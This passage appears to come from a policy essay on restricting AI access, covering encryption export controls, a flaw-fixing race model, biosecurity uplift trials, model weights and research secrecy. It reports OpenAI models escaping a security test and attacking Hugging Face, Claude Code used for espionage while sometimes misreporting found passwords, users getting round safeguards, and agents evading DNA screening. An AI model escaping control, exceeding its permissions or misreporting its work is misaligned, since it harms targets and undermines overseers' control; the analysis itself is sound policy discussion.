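Export controls had more effect. The government treated encryption software as a munition, and from 1992 it offered quick approval to mass-market products with keys of only 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to foreigners. A computer testing a million keys a second could try all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in 13 days, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days. A billion computers, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

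By then, export controls were failing to keep encryption software inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Four months later it stopped adding deliberate errors to civilian GPS signals.

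The weakened versions caused trouble long afterwards, because many programs kept the old settings to stay compatible. In March 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, which someone in control of a café's wireless network could use against a customer:

1. The customer's browser asks a website for a secure connection, and the attacker changes the request to ask for the old export-grade encryption.
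2. The website replies with a short key of the kind once approved for foreigners, and a bug makes the browser accept it.
3. The attacker breaks the key with about $100 of rented computing power, and can then read or alter what passes between them.

About a third of secure websites with trusted certificates still accepted the short keys, including the NSA's public site. Researchers used other remnants of the export rules in the Logjam attack later that year and the DROWN attack in 2016. The US government had meant the rules to weaken encryption abroad, but 15 years after it dropped them, they still left Americans exposed as well.

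This history is strong evidence against deliberately weakening a protective tool that everyone uses. It is weaker evidence for releasing every AI capability, because encryption mostly protects its owner's data and cannot break into someone else's computer. Wide access to encryption has also helped criminals hide from the police, and outsiders cannot know how much intelligence the NSA gained or lost. Still, encryption is close to what Buterin means by a defensive technology, while an AI model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders.

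### The race between finding and fixing flaws

When attackers and defenders have the same tool, the result depends on who finds a flaw first and how long the fix takes to reach users. In a simple model, a program has one serious flaw. Attackers and defenders each find it at random, at average rates of *a* and *d* per month, and a fix takes *L* months to install.

The chance that defenders find the flaw first is *d*/(*a* + *d*). But attackers must also fail to find it while users are installing the fix, and the chance of that is *e*^(−*aL*), where *e* is about 2.718. Multiplying the two gives:

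*Chance that the fix comes first = d/(a + d) × e^(−aL)*

| Case | *a* | *d* | *L* | Chance that the fix comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 68% |
| Both sides ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 1 | 28% |
| Both sides and installation ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 68% |
| Only defenders ten times faster | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 88% |

The rates are invented, so the percentages only illustrate how giving everyone the same tool can leave people less safe. When both sides speed up equally, defenders still find the flaw first 75% of the time, but faster attackers have more chances to find it during the month it takes to install the fix. Even defenders who found every flaw instantly would win only 37% of the time against those attackers, because installation would still take a month.

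The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much damage can result when people are slow to install a security fix. The NSA had found a flaw in Windows and kept it secret for its own use, but someone stole the agency's attack code. Microsoft released a fix in March, and the thieves published the code in April. In May, WannaCry used the code to disable computers around the world whose owners had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals.

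Zuckerberg expects AI to speed up the installation of fixes as well as the discovery of flaws. That seems likely for a browser that updates itself, but the operator of a power station or a medical scanner has to test a change before relying on it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. GLM-5.3, for example, worked backwards from Mozilla's fixes for Firefox. If publication raised the attackers' rate from 0.1 to 1 during installation, the starting chance of 68% would fall to 28%.

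Real programs also have many flaws, and an attacker may need only one. With ten independent flaws and a 68% chance of fixing each in time, the chance of fixing all ten in time is about 2%. With an 88% chance for each, it is just over a quarter.

Defenders do better if they get a new model before attackers do, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave them that early access. If a model makes both sides ten times faster, a one-month head start for defenders raises the chance that the fix comes first from 28% to 68%, and a two-month head start raises it to 87%. Users in this example need a month to install a fix, but Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could threaten the country's lead in AI.

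He proposes to give defenders a head start without delaying the public release. Companies would give the government checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and send engineers to help it find and repair flaws in critical systems. This could work if an unfinished model found the most dangerous flaws and the fixes reached users before the public release. But an unfinished model may miss flaws that the finished one finds, and a small business's software may not count as critical. The government would also have to fix the flaws it found rather than keep them secret, as the NSA did with the Windows flaw.

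In the long run, defenders may have the advantage. Buterin expects software developers to use AI to find almost all the serious bugs in a program before they release it. He acknowledges that most security experts are less optimistic. Replacing the software already in use would also take years, and some old equipment never gets an update.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Zuckerberg cites a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, as evidence that open models help defenders. An AI agent broke into the company's systems, stole credentials and moved between several groups of servers over a weekend. Zuckerberg writes that companies such as Hugging Face relied on widely available open models "to patch vulnerabilities".

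Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyze a record of more than 17,000 actions by an attacker and work out what had happened. The company first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days. It reconstructed the order of events, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys.

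Hugging Face also fixed the flaws that had let the attacker in, but it does not credit a model with the repair. Zuckerberg is therefore right that an open model helped the company respond but, by the company's account, wrong about what it used the model for. Using an open model also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own systems, which a hosted model could not have done.

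OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the attacker was a group of its own models, including one never meant for release, that had escaped from a security test. The incident therefore provides little evidence about what criminals do with open-weight models. It is equally consistent with Zuckerberg's warning that models kept inside a company can be dangerous and with Platformer's concern about control.

In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Willison (2026) fears that limits on hosted models may make people less safe, because defenders run into the limits while attackers can use open-weight models that have few or none. Hugging Face says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other companies to have a capable model running on their own machines before an attack.

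Trusted access can solve part of the same problem. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the incident, which let Hugging Face use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. But a company that first applies during an attack may lose time, and a small company may never have thought of applying.

### Harms with no quick defence

Biological weapons are a harder test of the argument than hacking, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software fix. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. If *L* is 11 months in the model above and attackers work at the slow rate of 0.1, even defenders who recognised every threat immediately would win only a third of the time.

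Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical risks differently from hacking. He points out that people have been able to make harmful substances for decades and have rarely done serious damage with them, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants AI companies to keep reducing these risks in their models, and says society should change its strategy if examples of harm begin to appear. Meanwhile, he wants governments to control dangerous materials, which he thinks is easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster.

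Wroe argues that this exception undermines the rule, because if a balance of power cannot be relied on against the most dangerous use of AI, it is not very reliable against hacking either. That goes a little too far, since people can repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a population. Platformer's objection is harder to answer. Waiting for examples of harm makes sense when the first one is small, but the first engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before anyone could adjust the strategy.

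Controlling materials works less well against viruses than against nuclear weapons, which need kilograms of fissile material. A virus copies itself, so a tiny amount may be enough to start an outbreak.

Buterin would rather prepare buildings and people with defences that do not depend on knowing which disease is coming. In *My response to AI 2027* he estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that detect infection within hours by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this reduction would lower that number to one or fewer, and outbreaks would die out. The estimates are rough guesses, and they assume that most buildings have filters, ultraviolet lamps and sensors before an outbreak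 begins.

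## The argument for restricting access: harm by a few users

Few buildings have the filters and sensors that Buterin's estimate assumes. Until more do, one person could kill a great many others by releasing a contagious disease. The main argument for restricting access to the strongest AI models starts from that danger. Mass killing requires both motive and ability. Few people have had the ability, and hardly any of them have wanted to use it. If an AI model gives the ability to anyone who asks, people are safe only if nobody with the motive asks, and among enough users somebody probably will.

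### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his alternative history, Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs will try to guess the reason, and if it bans the materials, it has to confiscate the country's glass and batteries. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy one city after another.

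Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and he thinks any large population contains some. The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still let these people threaten everyone. Suppose five semi-skilled people could make a weapon in a year. If it were one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it were a disease that could kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would last only a few years.

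Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. His general remedy goes far beyond limiting access and includes worldwide surveillance good enough to stop almost any individual from using such a technology to do harm. He also makes a narrower proposal for biology, that governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA. Hosted access to AI is similar, because the customer gets the product while the supplier keeps the machine and can see what was ordered.

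### Motive and ability

Amodei applies the argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He suggests that motive and ability may even be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. But none of these attackers used a contagious disease, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability.

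He fears that AI will break this correlation by giving a disturbed loner the skills of a virologist. He is less concerned about single facts than about a model that guides someone of average ability through a long process and helps whenever something goes wrong, as technical support does with a computer.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that violent people may not want to use biological weapons. An attack would take months of patience, might infect the attacker, and could not easily target a particular victim. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people are able to carry one out. He still thinks it reckless to rely on their preferences, because the motive has to arise only once and some terrorists are very patient.

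### Agents as unlicensed weapons

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks Amodei does not go far enough. Amodei mostly describes a model that gives advice, but in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Smith worries about agents that carry out tasks themselves. He imagines Eric, a teenager angry about a rejection, who gets round an agent's safeguards and tells it to design a lethal virus, find a laboratory to make it and have a sample sent to his home.

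Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun. Smith expects AI agents to become more dangerous than either, and asks why they need no licence. He admits that the public may own cars, which can also kill a crowd, because the economy would suffer badly without them, and that agents could be just as valuable. But he suspects the real reason agents are unregulated is that nobody has yet used one for mass murder. He thinks somebody will, and that people will recognise the danger only afterwards, as they did with airliners on 11 September 2001.

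Cars support his case better than he suggests. Governments let most adults drive, but they license drivers, register vehicles and usually require insurance, and they could treat the most capable agents similarly. Guns are a looser comparison, because the developer of a hosted agent can see a request and refuse it, while a gun maker is not there when someone pulls the trigger. Eric also needs a laboratory that will make a dangerous virus for a stranger, so the laboratory could stop him too.

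### One user among a billion

The argument depends heavily on the number of users. Suppose that each of *N* users has the same small chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that they act independently. Then:

*Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

If each user has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and there are a billion users, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 63%. The expected number is one a year, but some years have none. If only 200 vetted organisations have access, and each counts as one user, the chance falls to one in five million.

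| Case | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| A billion users, *p* = one in a billion | 63% |
| 200 vetted organisations, each counted as one user | 1 in 5 million |
| 200 vetted organisations with 1,000 users each | 1 in 5,000 |
| A billion users, model safeguards stop 90% of attempts | 9.5% |
| The same, and other defences stop 90% of the rest | 1% |
| A billion users, *p* = one in a trillion | 0.1% |

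The bottom row shows how much depends on *p*, which nobody has measured. At one in a billion, wide access looks reckless, but at one in a trillion it might be worth the risk. *p* should also count only the catastrophes that a user could not have caused without the model, which excludes an attack by a virologist who needed no help.

The total risk is about the same whether or not all users are equally dangerous. If 1,000 of the billion each had a one-in-a-thousand chance and the others had none, the yearly risk would still be 63%. But the remedy depends heavily on how the risk is distributed, because a check that kept out those 1,000 people would remove all of it and leave everyone else with access. Vetting for expertise is less reassuring, since it admits the people with the most ability. Ivins worked in a government biodefence laboratory and would probably have passed.

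Users are not independent either. Suppose that people find a reliable way round the safeguards in one year out of ten, and that each user's chance of causing a catastrophe is ten in a billion in that year and zero in the other nine. The average risk per user is the same as before, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year drops from 63% to 10%, with about ten catastrophes expected in the bad year.

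The most important omission from the simple calculation is safeguards and other defences. If they stop nine attempts in ten, the 63% risk it gives for one year becomes the risk for a whole decade. That is a large improvement, but the risk would still be far too high. The calculation is therefore a good reason to take rare harmful users seriously, but a poor basis for any particular limit on how many people should have access.

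### What trials in biology have found

Researchers estimate part of *p* by measuring uplift, how much a tool raises a person's ability compared with the other tools available, usually the internet without AI. Early trials found little uplift. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an OpenAI trial with 100 participants found at most a mild advantage from GPT-4, too small to rule out chance. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

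Better models produced larger effects on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published trials. In Anthropic's 2024 trial, 30 experts got no significant help from Claude 3. In its 2025 trial, people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the comparison group, and those using the smaller Sonnet 4 did 1.7 times as well. Amodei writes that such measurements led Anthropic to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

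The clearest positive result comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on computer-based problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biological security. Some had several leading models from 2025, and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI.

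Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information out of the models, despite any safeguards. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the risk could grow as people learn to use them well. But the study was small, and ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

Results from a real laboratory are much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups could use the internet. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got safety training but no scientific instructions, and the researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

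Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate to a quarter to models multiplying it by 2.6. People with models reached more of the intermediate steps, and 69% of them kept cells growing in culture, compared with 55% of the others. In an analysis of all the tasks together, which the team had not planned in advance, the estimated benefit was about 1.4 times, but the result was also consistent with no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

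Many people concluded that novices fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice was also to blame. One task began with a design choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly, but only 29 of them then tried something in the laboratory that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so hands-on skill may have been a lower barrier than it seemed.

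Rodriguez and his co-authors, who work at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This suggests a new trial would find more uplift, though better answers to old questions do not prove it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

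Such evidence arrives late. When Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, the models they had tested were already out of date. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The AI industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so companies could afford to run such trials much more often.

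Even a large uplift in laboratory skill would raise the risk of an attack by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. An attacker needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid notice as well as laboratory skill.

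### Misuse that developers have caught

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and points out that no law required Anthropic to act. Research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose, so the cases do not establish that anyone was planning an attack. They also involved trained scientists, whereas Amodei is most worried about people without training.

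The record is longer in cybersecurity. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November, the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

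These cases have no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the attackers would have managed without AI. AISI's tests on simulated networks are better controlled, but they measure what a model does alone. They show how much expert work an unskilled attacker could hand over to a model, not how much better a person becomes at attacking networks with its help.

Uplift is therefore better established in hacking than in laboratory biology, but the argument about one user among a billion fits hacking less well. Society already lives with thousands of hackers, but it could not live with thousands of people releasing new diseases. Amodei gives cyberattacks less space because they are much less likely to kill people and because defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

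### Why releasing the weights is a separate decision

Anthropic could catch all these users because their requests passed through its servers. If they had downloaded an open-weight model, Anthropic would have had no accounts to close, and probably nobody would have known about the misuse. Published cases of misuse therefore come mostly from hosted models, so they are poor evidence of which kind of model criminals prefer.

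In the calculation above, safeguards lower *p* for every user. Amodei describes two that Anthropic uses. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and it runs classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons. For some models the classifiers make up nearly 5% of the cost of answering users, and he worries that competitors will leave them out to save money. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can get around both safeguards.

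Beam, an open-weight model that the American company Reflection AI released in November 2026, illustrates the problem. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, a high rate for an open-weight model. These refusals protect the public from people who use the model without modifying it, including most impulsive users, but they do little against someone prepared to retrain it or download a version that somebody else has retrained.

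A company also can't take back published weights, so it has to judge the model's danger correctly before release, when the evidence is poor and the best kind of trial takes a year. If it hosts the model instead, it can start with wide access and tighten it when a trial or an incident shows that the model is more dangerous than expected. A published model may also become more capable after release, as people give it new tools and further training. For these reasons someone can consistently favour selling a hosted model to a billion people and oppose publishing its weights.

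### Non-proliferation in "Superintelligence Strategy"

The best-known plan for keeping dangerous AI from small groups is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain rival states. Terrorists have no data centres to sabotage, so it proposes a non-proliferation policy for them, like the ones governments use to keep fissile material, chemical weapons and dangerous germs from rogue actors.

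The plan covers chips, weights and the models themselves:

- Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, keep track of where the chips are and check that buyers still have them. Chips could also confirm their own location and stop working if someone moved them without permission.
- Developers would guard the weights of the most capable models against hackers and their own employees.
- Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and verify the identity of customers who need sensitive help, such as biologists.

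Tracking AI chips would make it harder for a hostile state to stockpile them. It would do less to stop a small group, which can run a copied model on a single rented server. Guarding weights protects a capability only until another developer publishes a similar model, and filters and identity checks work only while the model stays on the developer's servers. The plan therefore needs every leading developer, including those in China, to stop publishing weights once models become dangerous enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that China and the United States will cooperate because neither wants terrorists to have weapons of mass destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason, but they did not have companies competing to release the technology for free.

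### What is already available

Developers of open-weight models reply that a release adds danger only if the new model helps an attacker more than the models anyone can already download. Reflection AI applied this standard to Beam, comparing it with 12 other open models, and concluded that releasing it would have a limited effect on biological risk. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13, but four others scored at least 60%. All 13 scored above SecureBio's 31% reference figure for human experts. Such scores measure what a model knows, not how much it would help a person in a laboratory.

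The reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding Beam from everyone achieves very little if an attacker can already download a similar model, such as Kimi K3. But if developers apply it to every release, the danger can grow steadily. Suppose each new open model gives attackers 10% more help than the best one before it, and each developer considers 10% acceptable. After ten releases, the help is 2.6 times what it was, and no developer has broken its own rule. Developers would avoid this problem by using a fixed limit or by comparing each model with the help attackers can get from the internet alone.

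### Controlling the materials instead

Others would rather control physical materials, as governments did with uranium. An attacker who has only a genetic sequence must get someone to make the DNA, and the companies that sell it could check every order. Amodei supports making these checks compulsory. He notes that American federal law does not require them, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

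Screening DNA orders seems a better trade-off than restricting AI, since it affects a small industry and works against attackers whatever AI model they use, if any. But Amodei calls it a complement to model safeguards rather than a substitute. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing orders that evade screening, so screening and safeguards partly depend on each other. Attackers could also bypass suppliers by making DNA on small machines in their own laboratories, unless governments controlled those machines too, as Bostrom proposed.

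### What a few months are worth

The strongest objection to restricting access is that rivals will soon catch up. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a developer that restricts its model, or a country that restricts its developers, may not delay the spread of an ability for long.

Most of the value of delaying access comes from what people do during the delay. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year once everyone has a certain ability, and a restriction delays that by four months. The delay itself avoids a risk of about 3.5%. If nothing else changes, the risk over the following decade is still 65%. But if people use the four months to build defences that halve the yearly risk, the risk over the decade falls to 40%.

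In cybersecurity, defenders can use the delay before a model's wider release to repair software. Developers can repeat this delay with every new model, so that defenders always have abilities that attackers will get only some months later.

Four months is much less useful against a disease. Even the Covid-19 vaccines took longer, and fitting most buildings with air filters would take years. A restriction by one company could still prevent an attack while it was in place, and would give governments time to make DNA screening compulsory. But the companies that publish open weights would also have to take part to hold back a biological capability long enough to build the other defences.

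## Classified and proprietary research: what secrecy protects and what it costs

A capability can spread even if nobody publishes a model's weights, because a rival that learns how the developer trained the model may be able to build one like it. Some people therefore want to restrict research itself, but they use "restricting research" for two conflicting proposals. One would keep frontier research secret, by classifying it or by making firms guard it more closely. The other would limit how much secret research firms and states do, because outsiders cannot check it.

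### Clearances and trade secrets

The state keeps classified research secret by law. American officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage its release could do, although nuclear weapon data are secret from the start. To read classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know" that particular item. An agency grants the clearance after looking into the person's finances, foreign contacts and past. Officials divide the most sensitive programmes into compartments, so that someone cleared for one cannot read about another.

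Proprietary research is research that a firm keeps secret or controls as its property. American law protects a trade secret as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Staff sign agreements not to disclose it, and someone who steals it to benefit a foreign government can get up to 15 years in prison. But California, where most of the leading American AI firms are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a researcher there can take her experience to a rival, though not her files.

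Firms can also publish less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. A firm can keep a whole model private, so that outsiders cannot study its answers and may not know it exists.

| | Classified research | Proprietary research |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is secret | Officials, or Congress for nuclear data | The firm |
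| Who may see it | People with a clearance and a need to know | Staff and partners under contract |
| If an outsider makes the same discovery | The state can sometimes forbid publication | The outsider may use and publish it |
| Who can check the work | Cleared inspectors and congressional committees | Anyone the firm admits or the law requires |

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

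Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for secrecy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI might arrive in about three years and that the leading laboratories were only as secure as an ordinary start-up. He wanted to protect both the model weights and the "algorithmic secrets", the methods for training better models.

Stealing the weights of GPT-4 would not have helped China much, in his view. But a stolen model that could do AI research would let China automate its own research immediately, and the American lead would vanish. He considered the methods even more urgent, because the laboratories were already discovering them. He estimated that better methods were making computing power about three times as effective each year (half an order of magnitude), so a lead in methods is worth extra hardware:

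*Value of a lead of t years = 10^(t/2) times as much computing power*

By this estimate, a two-year lead is equivalent to having ten times as much computing power, and a three-month lead to having only 1.3 times as much. Aschenbrenner predicted that, without better security, the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

His remedy resembled a weapons programme. Researchers would need clearances, accept constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, and work in sealed rooms built for handling intelligence. The data centres would be cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases. He applied these restrictions to the computers that run models for users as well as those that train them, since both hold the weights. That would end ordinary hosted access to these models, which customers reach over the internet.

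Aschenbrenner thought firms could manage the first steps themselves. He pointed to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. But he saw no substitute for the state against a determined Chinese effort, because the state can vet staff and imprison people who leak.

He answered the complaint that all this security would slow research by saying that America would do better to keep a lead growing at 90% of the speed than to give the whole lead away. A laboratory that works 10% more slowly loses 2.4 months of progress over two years. In terms of the race alone, the security is therefore worthwhile if it sets rivals back by more than 2.4 months over the same period.

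Events since then fit his forecast only loosely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, and published a paper explaining its training method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' answers. Security clearances for staff would not have prevented that kind of leak. Open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, which could be due to stolen secrets, independent discovery or both. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can tell how much each contributed.

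### Laboratory security since 2024

According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0 in 2024, on a scale where level 4 gave some chance of stopping the most capable states. Laboratories have since concentrated on protecting model weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced more than 100 security controls. It required two people to approve access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them.

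That limit works because model weights are far larger than the answers a model produces. If the data centre lets out only 10 megabits a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes more than nine days instead of minutes, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic did not claim that these controls were sufficient against the most sophisticated state attackers. A task force of about 40 people from across the industry aims to make protection against such attackers available to American laboratories within three years.

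Limiting data transfers does not protect a method short enough to fit on one page. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files on the company's AI hardware and software into the notes program on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner cited the indictment to show how easily someone could steal even from Google. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets.

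In October 2026 researchers at the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. They needed less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, October 2026). Anthropic said the intrusion exposed some customers' contact details but no weights or source code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called it the scariest of the recent hacks and noted that OpenAI also relies on Slack, the message service involved. Engineers discuss their methods in such messages, so an intruder can learn a company's methods even if its weights are well guarded.

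### What secrecy did for the Manhattan Project

People on both sides cite the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner's main example is Enrico Fermi's graphite measurement. Fermi reluctantly withheld it in 1940, which left Walther Bothe's error in Heidelberg uncorrected. Aschenbrenner concludes that this doomed the German project, which is probably too strong. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result and told the army, which judged pure graphite too expensive. The historian Mark Walker gives more weight to the army's decision in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale.

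Self-censorship also failed at least twice. Leo Szilard asked the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to hold back his results in early 1939, but Joliot-Curie published, and within days German scientists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives. When the Americans did stop publishing, their silence was itself a clue to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who wrote to Stalin in 1942 that they must be working on a bomb because the leading American names had disappeared from the journals. According to Hatz's review, Katja Grace considers Szilard's success limited or ambiguous, though she thinks his efforts prepared the way for official censorship.

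The Army's own secrecy was far stricter, but Soviet intelligence still got through it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It still took four years to catch up, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors. A stolen AI model needs no such preparation, so a leak could do more damage than it did in 1945, which makes secrecy more valuable.

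According to Hatz, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues from the spying that even with security as good as Los Alamos's, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans to postpone AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because the leader would have very little time left to do it. Aschenbrenner sees the same danger, but he wants to protect a lead of one or two years so that there will be time for safety.

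Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage deliberation within organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. During the Manhattan Project, for example, Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. Soviet intelligence had by then known of the project for years.

Secrecy also hid dangers from the people who faced them. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge plant did not know what their uranium was for and were storing it in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction. Los Alamos had to insist that the Army let him explain the danger.

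### University limits and the 1985 directive

Opposition to secret research grew strong at American universities during the Vietnam War. In April 1969 students occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory, which did classified work for the Pentagon. Stanford's faculty adopted rules that year against research whose results had to stay secret, and in 1970 the university cut its ties with the Stanford Research Institute, a large military contractor. MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems, and the lab became the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973.

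These rules kept most of the campus open, but they did not reduce secret research in the country. Both laboratories that left continued working for the military, without university oversight. MIT also kept Lincoln Laboratory, which still does classified research away from the main campus.

The next dispute was about unclassified research. In 1982 authors withdrew about 100 papers from an engineering conference in San Diego after the Pentagon objected that Soviet scientists would learn from them. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that open university research accounted for very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. President Reagan accepted much of the panel's reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189, of September 1985. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government has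 to classify any it needs to control, which ruled out a vague category of work that was unclassified but still unpublishable.

Export law makes a similar distinction. If a firm shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to fundamental research that a university intends to publish.

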